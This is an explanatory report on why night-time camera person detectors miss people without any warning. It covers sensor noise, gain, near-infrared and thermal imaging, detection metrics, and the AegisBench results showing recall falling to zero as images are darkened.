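# Silent failure and adversarial attack in night-time camera detection

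## What a night-time camera detector does and when its failure is silent

Night-time camera detection uses software to find people in images taken in darkness or poor light. It is most commonly used for security. A fixed camera covers a yard, a fence or a railway line where nobody should be after hours, and the software raises an alarm if somebody appears. The main component of such a system is a detector, a model that takes an image and returns boxes around objects, each with a class such as "person" or "vehicle" and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

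A detector can put a box where there is nobody, which usually causes a false alarm that a guard can check. It can also miss a person, which usually leaves the guard nothing to check. The miss may be caused by darkness or by an adversarial attack, a deliberate change to the scene, the light or the image, chosen to make a model err. In both cases the system keeps running and its output looks the same as on a quiet night.

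### From the sensor to the guard

A night-time camera detector receives a picture that the camera has already adjusted to suit the light. Light passes through the lens onto the sensor, a grid of cells that turn it into electrical charge. In a colour camera, a mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers the cells. An image processor then works out the full colour of every pixel, adjusts the brightness and reduces noise. Much of this happens automatically. ONVIF's *Imaging Service Specification* (2022), from an industry body that publishes common interfaces for security cameras, lists exposure time, gain (electronic amplification of the signal) and noise reduction among a camera's settings. In automatic mode, the camera adjusts exposure and gain within set limits.

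The detector proposes many candidate boxes, most with very low confidence scores, and a clean-up step removes duplicates that cover the same object. A deployed system then discards any box that scores below a set value, called the operating threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the detector gives the walker a score of 0.45, the system discards the box, and the later stages receive the same output as they would from an empty yard.

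The boxes that survive go into what ONVIF's *Analytics Service Specification* (2026) calls a scene description, which lists the objects in each analysed frame with a timestamp, positions and, where the software supplies them, classes with likelihoods. A rule engine compares this list with rules that the installer has drawn onto the scene, such as a line that nobody may cross or a polygon around a protected area. A breach produces an event, which can trigger an action. For example, according to the user manual for Object Analytics, software from the camera maker Axis, a rule can apply to people or vehicles that cross a line or stay in an area longer than a set time, and the response can be to record video, play an audio message or alert security staff. The software can also filter out small animals and moving leaves, according to Axis's documentation for programmers.

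The last step in the chain is a human operator, who is often responsible for more cameras than one person can watch and relies on alarms to know where to look. If the software discarded the walker's box because its score was below the threshold, no rule triggers an alarm, and the operator has no particular reason to check that camera. If the site records only when the software detects something, there will also be no footage to review the next morning.

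### How cameras see in the dark

Night cameras get their picture in one of three ways, and a detector faces a different kind of image in each.

The simplest way to get an image at night is to amplify whatever visible light there is, by keeping the shutter open longer and turning up the gain. The picture can still be in colour, and near a street lamp it may be good. But a longer exposure blurs anything that moves, and gain amplifies noise along with the signal.

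*Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (Niu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how near-infrared cameras usually work. By day, a filter in front of the sensor blocks infrared light and the camera records ordinary colour. At night, the camera disables the filter and switches on lamps, typically mounted around the lens, that emit light at a wavelength of about 850 nanometres. Silicon sensors detect this light, although it is invisible to people. The sensor's red, green and blue channels respond almost equally at that wavelength, so the picture comes out grey. Dyed fabrics also reflect near-infrared light in much the same way whatever their visible colour, so a patterned jacket can appear as a uniform pale patch.

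A thermal camera records the heat radiation that objects emit, so it needs no lamp. A person shows up because skin and clothing usually differ in temperature from the ground or wall behind them. The camera does not record colour, and it loses most fine detail, such as a face or a printed pattern.

The near-infrared arrangement matters for testing because a single camera produces two very different kinds of picture each day. In the automatic setting that ONVIF describes, the camera's exposure algorithm controls when the filter moves, and the installer can adjust the light level and delay for the switch. A detector trained mostly on colour images will then receive grey ones every evening, while the alarm rules stay the same. This is domain shift, a difference between the images a detector was trained on and those it receives in use.

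### Silent and loud failures

A silent failure is a wrong output, most often a missed person, with no error, warning or visible sign. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026), a paper on predicting such misses while a detector runs, uses a slightly narrower definition, in which the detector returns an empty result although objects are present. The wider definition is more useful for surveillance because it includes the case where a detector boxes only one of two intruders. The operator sees an alarm, finds one person and may well stop looking.

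Existing equipment can already report loud failures. ONVIF defines a set of tampering events, one of which signals a loss of video, for instance because somebody has cut the analogue line from the camera. Others signal that the picture is too blurry, too bright or too dark, or that a large part of the scene has suddenly changed. These events are useful, but under the specification they are expected only from devices that support the feature, and they cover only gross image faults. The "too dark" event, for example, is meant for a covered camera whose signal is mostly black. A dim yard under high gain can give a grey, grainy picture that is far from black but may still be too poor for the detector.

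A camera can have many kinds of fault and still produce a picture. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), a vehicle study, examined faults in the lens, colour filter, sensor and image processor, but excluded cases with no output image. In one comparison, average precision (an accuracy score explained below) fell from 87% to 60% for the least affected detector and from 89% to 57% for the most affected. A human viewer could still easily see some of the vehicles that the detectors no longer detected.

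In this report, a silent failure is one in which a component keeps delivering output on time and in the right format, but the content is wrong. This is close to the opposite of "fail-silent" in fault-tolerant computing, which describes a component that either gives correct output or stops giving any. Engineers want components to be fail-silent because other parts of the system can detect that one has stopped and take over its work. A camera that shuts down when it finds a fault in its own memory is fail-silent, and its failure would be obvious in a control room because the screen would go blank.

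### Why an empty output is ambiguous

On most nights, a surveillance detector reports nothing most of the time. That output is correct when the yard is empty, but the detector gives the same output when it cannot pick out a person in front of it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) make the same point in *AegisBench* about drone searches for missing people, where a frame without detections looks exactly like a frame that the software has searched correctly.

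The data format does little to expose a silent failure. To save bandwidth, ONVIF allows a device to skip frames in which it has detected no objects, as long as the last frame it sent was empty. The receiver should then assume that all later frames are empty until a non-empty one arrives. ONVIF recommends that devices regularly send a description, even an empty one, to show that the analytics engine is operational, but a detector that misses everybody can still pass this check. An object that has stopped moving can also drop out of the list after the software marks it as idle, so even a correct detector may report an empty frame while somebody stands still in view.

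A small calculation shows how little an empty log can say. Suppose a person is present in 1 of every 10,000 minutes, and a detector finds the person in 95% of those minutes. This share is its recall. How likely is it that somebody is there in a minute when the detector reports nothing? Write *p* for the share of minutes with a person, *r* for recall and *f* for the chance of a false alarm in an empty minute. By Bayes' rule, the answer is

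*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, this comes to 0.000005, or about 1 in 200,000, so silence from the working detector makes a person's presence 20 times less likely. If the detector's recall is zero, the formula returns *p* itself, 1 in 10,000. Its silence then carries no information, because the probability is the same as it would be without a camera.

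Yet the two logs look almost the same. Over ten thousand minutes, or just under a week, the working detector will report a person in about one minute, on average, and the blind detector in none. If the minutes with people fall at random, the working detector's log will also be empty in about 39% of such periods. The blind detector is right in 99.99% of minutes.

Waiting longer helps only if the operator knows how often people come by. If somebody comes by about once a week, a working detector would stay silent for four periods in a row only about 2% of the time, so a careful operator might become suspicious. But many operators install a camera because they do not know how often people come by. False alarms also hide the failure, because a detector that misses every person may still react now and then to headlights or a swaying branch, which makes its log look like that of a working system.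 To tell a working detector from a failed one, someone has to compare the output with minutes when they know from another source that a person was there.

### Recall, precision and average precision

Researchers make that comparison with labelled images, in which annotators have drawn a box around every person. To decide whether a detector's box counts as a hit, they usually measure its overlap with the annotator's box. This measure, also called intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. For example, a person's true box might be 40 pixels wide and 100 high. If the detector returns a box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover, so the overlap is 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, it falls to 0.33.

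Zimmermann et al. and Vinaykumar and Kamasani both require an overlap of at least 0.5, a common choice. Under this rule, the box shifted by 20 pixels counts as both a missed person and a false detection. A guard would probably not care, since the alarm would still point to the right part of the yard. Published miss rates can therefore overstate the operational problem when boxes are merely inaccurate.

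The remaining measures follow from counts of hits and errors. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images with 100 people in them, and a detector gives these invented results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Correct boxes | Wrong boxes | Recall | Precision | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 80% | 89% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 60 | 90% | 60% | 0.06 |

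Recall is the share of people present that the detector finds. At a threshold of 0.5 it is 80 out of 100, and the miss rate is the remaining 20%. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, here 80 out of 90. The false alarm rate is the number of wrong detections per image, or per camera per hour. The hourly rate is often more informative, because a camera that analyses five images a second with 0.01 wrong detections per image would produce 180 wrong boxes an hour. That many errors would give installers a strong reason to raise the threshold or add stricter alarm rules, both of which can lower recall.

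Mean average precision, or mAP, summarises the trade-off between precision and recall in one number. It is based on the area under the curve of precision against recall, traced as the threshold falls. With only the three points in the table, precision is 100% up to a recall of 50%, then 89% up to 80%, then 60% up to 90%, and the detector never finds the last tenth of the people. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.83. Researchers compute this area for each class of object and take the mean. In mAP50, a hit requires an overlap of at least 0.5.

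mAP is popular because it allows comparison between detectors without a choice of threshold. But a deployed system uses a threshold, so its performance can fall while mAP stays the same. If darkness multiplied every confidence score in the example by 0.625 and changed nothing else, the order of the boxes would stay the same and mAP would still be 0.83. But a box that used to score 0.8 would now score 0.5, and with the site's threshold unchanged, recall would drop from 80% to 50%. Vinaykumar and Kamasani deal with this by choosing each detector's threshold once, on clean images, and keeping it fixed for all the degraded ones, as a system in the field would. They also report mAP50, because a fixed threshold can make a failure look worse than it is.

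### Finding the person and finding the intruder

All of these measures count people in single images, but a security manager wants to know whether the system found the intruder at any point during the visit. Per-frame recall is the share of people's appearances in individual frames that the detector finds. Per-event recall is the share of intrusions in which the detector finds the person in at least one frame. These two measures can differ greatly.

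If an intruder is in view for ten seconds and the software analyses five frames a second, the detector has 50 frames in which to find them. If each frame were an independent attempt, even a poor detector with a per-frame recall of 10% would work very well as an alarm, because its chance of at least one hit would be 1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or 99.5%.

But frames of the same person are far from independent. The dark coat, the distance and the lighting change little between frames, so whatever made the detector miss the person in one frame is usually still present in the next. At the other extreme, a detector could find one intruder in ten in every frame and never find the other nine. Its per-frame recall would also be 10%, and so would its per-event recall. Real systems lie somewhere between the two extremes, and per-frame recall alone is not enough to tell where.

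The alarm rule also affects per-event recall. If the site suppresses stray boxes by requiring three detections in a row, a detector with 10% per-frame recall would raise an alarm for only about 4% of intruders, even with independent frames. Per-event recall should therefore be measured on the complete system, with the site's own rules and threshold. An industry standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), covers the testing and grading of video analytics on events such as intrusion, line crossing and loitering, and lists night among its degrees of difficulty.

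It is important to report night-time results separately, because an average can hide a total failure. Suppose a test films 900 people by day and 100 at night. A detector that finds 95% of people by day and nobody at night has an overall recall of 85.5%. That looks decent, and a buyer who saw only the overall figure could not tell that the detector finds nobody at night. At a site where four out of five intruders come at night, the same detector would find 19% of all intruders.

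## Imaging theory: what darkness takes out of the picture

A digital camera measures light by counting electrons, and at night it has few electrons to count. This limits how well any software can tell a person from the background. Engineers can calculate the limit for a given sensor and amount of light.

### The signal-to-noise ratio of a pixel

During an exposure, each pixel on a sensor receives photons, the particles of light. A fraction of these photons release one electron each, and the camera converts the resulting charge into a number. The signal, *S*, is the average number of electrons the pixel collects.

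The number varies from frame to frame even when nothing in the scene changes. One reason is that photons arrive at random moments, which causes shot noise. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the variance is *S* and the typical deviation is √*S*. The electronics also add an error when they measure the charge. This is read noise, with a typical deviation of *r* electrons at any brightness. Because the two errors are independent, their variances add up to *S* + *r*², and the signal-to-noise ratio is

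*S* / √(*S* + *r*²)

The European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring cameras, EMVA (2021), uses the same formula with an extra term for rounding. For a read noise of 3 electrons, it gives these values:

| Electrons collected | Typical noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | Ratio without read noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.8 | 31.5 | 31.6 |
| 45 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
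| 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The drop from 1,000 electrons to 45 is a loss of about 4.5 stops, where each stop halves the light. Photographic standards treat a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 as excellent and 10 as acceptable. EMVA defines the weakest detectable signal as the one with a ratio of 1.

A better sensor would bring only limited improvement, as the last column shows. Cooling and better electronics can reduce read noise, but shot noise comes from the light itself, as *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) explains. At 45 electrons, a sensor with no read noise would raise the signal-to-noise ratio only from 6.1 to 6.7.

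Noise in real sensors also differs from the simple formula. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) models read noise with a distribution that makes extreme values more likely than a bell curve does, and adds row noise, an error shared by all pixels in a row. Averaging along the row does not reduce this error, so faint stripes can remain where the formula predicts a smooth picture.

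*S* depends on the camera as well as the light level at the site. Two cameras viewing the same scene can collect different numbers of photons per pixel because, as *Dynamic Low-light Imaging with Quanta Image Sensors* (2020) points out, the number depends on exposure time and sensor size. A test result in lux, the usual unit of illumination, therefore does not carry over from one camera to another.

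### From a pixel to a person

A detector can find a person only if the person differs from the background in the image. If a coat reflects 20% less light than the wall behind it, a wall pixel in good light might collect 1,000 electrons and a coat pixel 800. The difference is 200 electrons and its typical noise is about 43, a ratio of 4.7. If the wall pixel collects only 45 electrons and the coat pixel 36, the ratio falls to 0.9, and with 10 and 8 electrons it is 0.33. At that level, a single pixel gives almost no evidence of whether it shows coat or wall.

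But a person covers many pixels, and averaging over *n* pixels with independent noise improves the ratio by a factor of √*n*. A nearby figure 30 pixels wide and 80 high covers 2,400 pixels, which raises the ratio at 10 electrons from 0.33 to about 16. A distant figure 3 pixels wide and 8 high covers only 24, so its ratio is 1.6 at 10 electrons and 4.4 at 45.

A ratio of 1.6 is too low for a reliable alarm. Noise alone would produce an equally strong pattern in about 5% of places, so a picture with 10,000 places where a distant figure might stand would contain about 500 false candidates. At a ratio of 4.4, the expected number is well below one. These are best-case figures because they assume plain surfaces and a detector that knows exactly what size and shape to look for.

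### Gain and exposure time

The simplest way to make a dark picture look normal is to multiply every pixel value by the same number. If a pixel has collected 45 electrons, a gain of 22 makes it about as bright as one that collected 1,000. But the gain also multiplies the noise by 22, so the signal-to-noise ratio is still 6.1.

The one exception is that amplifying the signal before the camera rounds it to a whole number can reduce the effect of that rounding. For example, if one step in the output stands for 10 electrons, rounding adds an error of about 2.9 electrons, almost as much as the read noise in the table. Ten times more gain before rounding cuts this error to 0.29 electrons. Digital gain is applied after rounding, so it doesn't reduce the error.

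A longer exposure improves the signal-to-noise ratio because the pixel collects more photons. For a pixel with a signal of 45 electrons, doubling the exposure time raises the ratio from 6.1 to 9.0. The real improvement is slightly smaller because the sensor's own heat also releases electrons, and more of them accumulate during a longer exposure.

A longer exposure causes more motion blur. Suppose a person walks across the view at 1.5 metres per second, at a distance where the picture has 60 pixels per metre and the person is about 100 pixels high. During an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the person moves 0.9 pixels. To make up for a loss of 4.5 stops, the camera would need an exposure of 0.22 seconds, during which the person would move 20 pixels. That is about two thirds of the width of the shoulders and more than the width of a leg. The legs would largely blend into the background,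 and a runner would blur even more.

The effect of blur depends mainly on its length relative to the size of the person. Vinaykumar and Kamasani applied a blur 100 pixels long to one set of drone images and 16 pixels long to another, although most people in both sets covered a similar number of pixels. The long blur removed almost every detection, while the short one left recall between 33% and 48%. They did not repeat the test with blur scaled to body size, so other differences between the two sets may have contributed.

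### Denoising, compression and automatic exposure

Most cameras process the picture further before a detector receives it. Noise reduction usually averages each pixel with its neighbours or with the same pixel in earlier frames. Averaging over a square of 5 by 5 pixels cuts independent noise to a fifth. In the middle of a large coat, this leaves the contrast unchanged. But a leg one pixel wide loses four fifths of its contrast, because most of the square covers the background. The leg's ratio of contrast to noise therefore does not improve, and its outline is lost.

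Averaging frames over time reduces noise in the still parts of a scene but can erase a person walking through it. If the camera averages 16 frames, noise falls to a quarter of its single-frame level. If the walker covers a given pixel in only two of those frames, the contrast there falls to an eighth, so the contrast-to-noise ratio is half what it was in a single frame. Many cameras try to avoid this by averaging less where something moves, but movement is hard to tell from noise in a very noisy picture.

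In very dark areas, noise would push some pixel values below zero, but the camera records them as zero. In an example from *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, a draft textbook chapter, a near-black pixel is at zero in about 44% of frames. Averaging such a pixel across frames therefore gives a value that is too bright. The error is larger for a dark coat than for a slightly lighter wall, so the difference between them shrinks.

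Video compression can remove a faint figure in a similar way. Common methods divide the picture into blocks, describe each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and round the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. With a step of 10, a pattern of strength 4 becomes zero. Noise makes this worse because it takes a lot of data to store, so an encoder with a fixed data limit will use larger steps. The encoder may also save data by copying a block from the previous frame if little seems to have changed, and a dim person may be too small a change to prevent this. A detector inside the camera can avoid these losses by working on the picture before compression, but a detector on a central server usually cannot.

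Automatic exposure may reduce the signal itself. A single exposure cannot hold detail in both very bright and very dark areas, so the camera has to compromise. If a car turns its headlights towards the camera and the exposure drops by two stops, a figure in the shadows that gave 45 electrons per pixel will give 11. Its signal-to-noise ratio then falls from 6.1 to 2.5, although the picture as a whole may still look well exposed.

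### What processing can and cannot recover

Information theory has a general result about such steps, the data processing inequality. Let *y* be the fact of interest, such as whether a person is present, *x* the sensor's recording and *z* any processed version of it. Then

*I*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *I*(*z*, *y*)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing can preserve what the recording reveals about the person or lose some of it, but it cannot add to it. Software that has learned what people look like can draw a sharp figure into a noisy patch. The extra detail comes from its training images, so it is no evidence that somebody was there.

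Processing can still help real detectors, because the inequality concerns the information available to an ideal detector, and real detectors use only part of it. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) shows that a processing step before classification can improve the accuracy of classifiers that learn from a limited number of examples. The size of the gain depends on the number of training examples, how different the classes are and how evenly the examples are divided between them.

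A picture that looks better to people is not always better for software. *Dirty Pixels* (2017) shows noisy, blurred images that a pretrained classifier misclassified both before and after standard denoising. Training the image processing and the classifier together produced a system that classified these images correctly, although the processed pictures had more visible noise and artefacts.

Gain provides the clearest example for person detection. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, took photographs of 500 well-lit people, from a dataset with many traffic scenes, and darkened them with a model of the sensor's noise. With the gain unchanged, mAP fell from 0.29 at 965 electrons per pixel to 0.18 at 43 and 0.00 at 3. When they raised the gain to offset the lost light, mAP was 0.29, 0.28 and 0.20 at the same levels. (These scores are low even in good light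 because they average over overlap requirements as strict as 0.95.)

Finer rounding may explain part of the improvement. Apart from that, the brighter pictures contained no more information than the dark ones, so the detector caused much of the failure when no gain was applied. Gain would probably help less with a small, distant figure. On the dataset's real photographs, mAP was 0.11 for people whose boxes covered less than about 14,500 pixels (roughly 80 by 180) and at least 0.36 for larger ones.

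### Near-infrared light

A near-infrared camera brings its own light, which weakens quickly with distance. As light from a lamp spreads out, it covers an area that grows with the square of the distance, so a person twice as far away receives a quarter of the light per unit of area. The person's image also shrinks to a quarter of the area. The light that reaches the lens from the person therefore falls by a factor of 16, but it lands on a quarter as many pixels, so the signal per pixel falls by a factor of four, or two stops. If a person at 5 metres gives 1,000 electrons per pixel and is 400 pixels high, then with the same exposure and no other light:

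| Distance | Electrons per pixel | Signal-to-noise ratio | Height in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1,000 | 31 | 400 |
| 10 m | 250 | 16 | 200 |
| 20 m | 63 | 7.4 | 100 |
| 50 m | 10 | 2.3 | 40 |

A distant person is thus both noisier and smaller, and the detector has fewer pixels over which to average the noise.

Clothes also lose their colours and patterns in near-infrared light, which removes differences that a detector might otherwise use. Niu and colleagues photographed the same clothes through several filters. Patterns faded with a filter that let through everything beyond 700 nanometres, and faded further in a narrow band around 850 nanometres. If the wall behind a person is as pale as the clothes, the person's outline has little contrast. Niu and colleagues argue that a detector trained on such plain shapes may fail on an unusual pattern, and their attack exploits this weakness.

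Because the lamps surround the lens, any surface that reflects light straight back to its source also reflects it into the camera. Ordinary cloth scatters light in all directions, but the reflective strips on a safety vest return most of it the way it came. Such a strip can saturate the sensor, so that its pixels reach their maximum value and record no further detail. If the camera then lowers its exposure automatically, the rest of the picture darkens, including anyone without reflective clothing. Objects near the lens can have the same effect. A spider's web 25 centimetres from the lamps receives 400 times as much light per unit of area as a person at 5 metres.

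### Thermal contrast

Thermal cameras work without visible light, but they need differences in temperature. They typically record radiation with wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, and *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a vehicle study, describes how they form an image from very small relative differences. A person in a jacket with a surface temperature of 28°C stands out clearly against a wall at 10°C, but on a warm night the wall may be at 27°C, only one degree cooler. A wall heated by the sun all day may start the evening warmer than the jacket and end the night cooler, so at some point the two will match. The face and hands may still stand out, but they cover few pixels at a distance. Ordinary glass is opaque at these wavelengths, so a person behind a closed window is hidden at any temperature.

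Later processing can reduce a small difference further. Thermal sensors used in vehicles record 14 or 16 bits per pixel, and the camera usually converts these to the 8 bits (256 levels) that detectors expect. If the camera spreads a scene of 5 to 45°C evenly over these levels, a difference of one degree covers about six of them. If a lamp at 200°C enters the view and the camera stretches the scale to include it, the same difference covers just over one level.

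Many thermal cameras use uneven scales to prevent this. Plateau equalisation, a common method, limits the number of levels that the most frequent temperatures take up and gives the rest to less frequent ones. But Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that in scenes with very varied temperatures the method behaves like an even scale, so a hot object can still lower the contrast of a pedestrian. They caused this deliberately with heat lamps.

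### The limit and the detector

The electron count, the read noise, and the person's contrast and size limit how reliably any detector can find the person. No software can reliably find the 24-pixel figure at 10 electrons in a single frame, however much training it has had. More frames or a different sensor could help because they would supply new information.

Theory cannot predict how far short of this limit a particular detector will fall. In one of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, with 1.6 stops of light removed, one detector still found 45% of the people in images where another found nobody. Both had the same pixels, so the second detector failed to use information that was there. At a loss of about 4.5 stops, every detector they tested found nobody. They leave open whether low brightness or noise was the main cause, and propose to test this by varying the noise while keeping the brightness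 equal. The gain experiment by Pais and colleagues suggests that brightness could account for much of the loss, but it covered only one detector and mostly large figures. A buyer who wants to know the light level at which a product stops finding people will have to measure it.

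## Benchmark tests: how many people detectors miss as light falls

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled images and scoring rules that lets researchers compare detectors under the same conditions. To measure the effect of darkness, they either collect photographs taken at night or darken daylight photographs using a model of the camera's physics.

Detectors reach an mAP of about 0.80 on a well-known collection of dark photographs, but three detectors found no people in darkened drone images. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in how the detectors were trained, how large the objects were and how bright the images were.

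### Real and artificial darkness

Photographs taken at night show the full effects of darkness, including noise, blur, glare from lamps and the camera's automatic corrections, so a high score on them is good evidence that a detector can work at night. A low score is harder to interpret because night photographs usually show different places and people from the daylight photographs used for comparison, and a detector may fail because the scene is unfamiliar rather than dark. The labels may also be incomplete, because annotators work from the same dark pictures. If they overlook someone the detector also misses, that miss isn't counted and the measured recall is too high.

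Artificially darkening an image keeps the scene, the people and their bounding boxes the same, so if a detector finds 89 of 100 people in the originals and 18 in the darkened copies, the darkening must have caused the difference. Researchers can also choose the light level and make as many images as they need. But the model of darkness may be wrong or incomplete. For example, a darkened daylight picture still has shadows cast by the sun, and it has no headlights or street lamps unless somebody adds them.

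A third option is to photograph the same scene with both a short and a long exposure, which gives real noise and a well-lit control. However, anything that moves between the two shots spoils the match, so such collections often contain only static scenes (Morawski, He and colleagues, 2024, *Leveraging Content and Context Cues for Low-Light Image Enhancement*).

### ExDark and the shortage of dark images

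For a long time, researchers had few dark images to test on. In *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, Loh and Chan (2018) estimated that dark images made up 0.23% of Microsoft COCO, a standard collection for training detectors, and 0.03% and 1.34% of two other large collections. Loh and Chan therefore assembled the Exclusively Dark dataset, or ExDark, which has 7,363 images with labelled objects from 12 classes. People are the most common class, with 7,460 of the 23,710 labelled objects.

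Most of the images came from photo-sharing sites and search engines, and Loh and Chan added film frames and their own photographs. They sorted the images into ten types of lighting. Some images are very dark, with hardly any visible detail. Others show a brightly lit object against a dark background, a room with a bright window, a street at twilight or an object in shadow during the day. Many of the conditions in ExDark are therefore much easier for a detector than an unlit yard.

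Loh and Chan also tested how much a model gains from dark training images. They took a standard image classifier, which names the main object in a picture but does not locate it, and trained it further on 4,800 images. When trained on bright images, it correctly classified 63% of bright test images and 43% of dark ones. When trained on dark images, it correctly classified 46% of bright test images and 63% of dark ones.

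An equal mix with the same total number of images gave 61% and 58%. Loh and Chan took this as a sign that bright and dark images need separate models. But a classifier trained on all 9,600 images was right for 63% of bright images and 64% of dark ones, as good as either specialist. The smaller mix's lower scores may therefore have come mainly from having half as many images of each kind.

The bright images came from COCO, where many objects are small or partly hidden, while the dark images came from ExDark, which mostly shows whole objects. The drop from 63% to 43% therefore reflects other differences between the two collections as well as darkness. It probably understates the effect of darkness, because the dark images were otherwise simpler.

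### The AegisBench results

Vinaykumar and Kamasani, both at a high school, avoided this problem by darkening the same pictures in steps. Their benchmark, AegisBench, was released as a preprint with public code and results. It uses two sets of drone images made for search and rescue. HERIDAL has 101 test images of wilderness taken from high altitude, containing 337 people. SARD has 862 test images from lower-altitude video of actors playing injured or lost people, containing 1,097 people in total.

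Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested three detectors with different designs. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, YOLOv11 predicts all its boxes in one pass, and RT-DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of a picture. They trained each detector on clear images from the same dataset and set its threshold to the value that best balanced precision and recall on other clear images.

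To darken a picture, Vinaykumar and Kamasani's software first converts the pixel values back to approximate amounts of light, since ordinary image files store brightness on a compressed scale. It multiplies these amounts by 0.33, 0.13 or 0.045, a loss of 1.60, 2.94 or 4.47 stops. It then shifts the colours slightly towards blue, adds shot noise and read noise, and converts the result back to an ordinary picture. The researchers compare the darkest level to a dim exposure at dusk.

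The table shows the share of people each detector found:

| Images | Detector | Threshold | Clear | −1.60 stops | −2.94 stops | −4.47 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL | Faster R-CNN | 0.99 | 74.5% | 45.1% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| HERIDAL | RT-DETR | 0.65 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HERIDAL | YOLOv11 | 0.45 | 76.9% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SARD | Faster R-CNN | 0.96 | 87.9% | 41.9% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
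| SARD | RT-DETR | 0.60 | 88.8% | 26.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| SARD | YOLOv11 | 0.30 | 89.1% | 18.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The loss of the first 1.60 stops, two thirds of the light, cost between 29 and 79 percentage points of recall. At 2.94 stops no detector found more than 11% of people, and at 4.47 stops all three found nobody in either dataset. (Even zero hits among 1,097 people would leave room for a true recall of up to about 0.3%.)

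Scores on clear images were little help in choosing a detector for use in the dark. On HERIDAL, RT-DETR had the highest recall in clear conditions but was the only detector to detect no people at the mildest level of darkness. Faster R-CNN had the lowest recall in clear conditions on both datasets but lost the least recall in the dark.

Darkness also lowered recall much more than most of the other conditions in the benchmark. On SARD, recall was 78% to 86% in the strongest simulated rain and 30% to 39% in the strongest smoke.

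### How far the zero can be trusted

Vinaykumar and Kamasani also report mAP50 because a fixed threshold can exaggerate a failure. At 4.47 stops, no detector scored above 0.010 on either dataset, so lowering the threshold would not have fixed the failure.

The confidence threshold mattered at milder levels of darkening. On SARD at 1.60 stops, RT-DETR kept 45% of its original mAP50 (0.421 of 0.929) but only 29% of its original recall. It probably still drew boxes around some of the people it missed, but gave those boxes scores just below the threshold.

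The result also held across repeated training runs. Training starts from partly random settings, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 on SARD three times with different random seeds. Recall was 18%, 20% and 23% at 1.60 stops, and zero in all three runs at 4.47 stops.

The noise model is a more serious concern. A camera with fixed settings has about the same read noise in any light, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani raised it from 0.010 to 0.018 to 0.028 as the light fell. If these values are fractions of full brightness, as the list of settings suggests, the effect is large. At the darkest level, a grey surface at 20% of full brightness would have a signal of 0.009 and read noise of 0.028, about three times as strong. If the read noise had stayed at 0.010, it would be about equal to the signal.

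The averaging rule from imaging theory gives a rough estimate of how the extra noise affects a detector. With read noise of 0.010, a person who covers 1,600 pixels, a typical size in these datasets, and is 20% darker than the ground would have a contrast-to-noise ratio of about 5 at the darkest level, enough for a good detector. With read noise of 0.028, the ratio would be about 1.8, too low to tell the person from random patterns. This estimate leaves out shot noise and treats the picture as grey, but it suggests that the extra noise caused part of the fall to zero, so the result should not be read as the effect of 4.47 stops alone.

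Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tested their SARD-trained YOLOv11 detector on images taken in real low light. They selected the 300 darkest images from part of VisDrone, a collection of drone pictures, and checked by eye that each showed dusk or night. The detector found 2 of the 759 people in these images.

Without a daytime control, this result is weaker support for the artificial test than it appears. VisDrone shows city streets with artificial light, while SARD shows actors in open terrain, and the people differ in size. If the same detector found 85% of people in VisDrone's daytime pictures, darkness would be the obvious cause of the failure, but if it found 5%, most of the failure would come from the unfamiliar scenes. Vinaykumar and Kamasani name this control as the first check to add. The result of 2 out of 759 shows that a detector with 89% recall on its own test images can fail almost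 completely on night pictures from elsewhere, but until somebody runs the control, little can be concluded about how much of that failure is due to darkness.

### Training on darkened images

If a detector fails in the dark because it was trained only on daylight images, adding dark images to its training should help. Vinaykumar and Kamasani gave each SARD detector a second round of training that added one copy of every image, darkened by 1.60 or 2.94 stops. They left the 4.47-stop level out of training and chose new thresholds on clear images.

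At that unseen level, recall rose from zero to 12% for Faster R-CNN, 6% for RT-DETR and 19% for YOLOv11, so even YOLOv11 still missed about four in five people. Because recall rose above zero, the darkened images must still have contained some information about the people that the original detectors failed to use.

The effect on other conditions, such as smoke and glare, varied by detector. Across 24 of these conditions, Faster R-CNN gained an average of 3.7 percentage points of recall, while YOLOv11 lost 1.9 and RT-DETR lost 4.3. RT-DETR also lost 3.0 points on clear images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani lowered Faster R-CNN's threshold on SARD from 0.96 to 0.65 when they chose it again, which may explain some of its gain.

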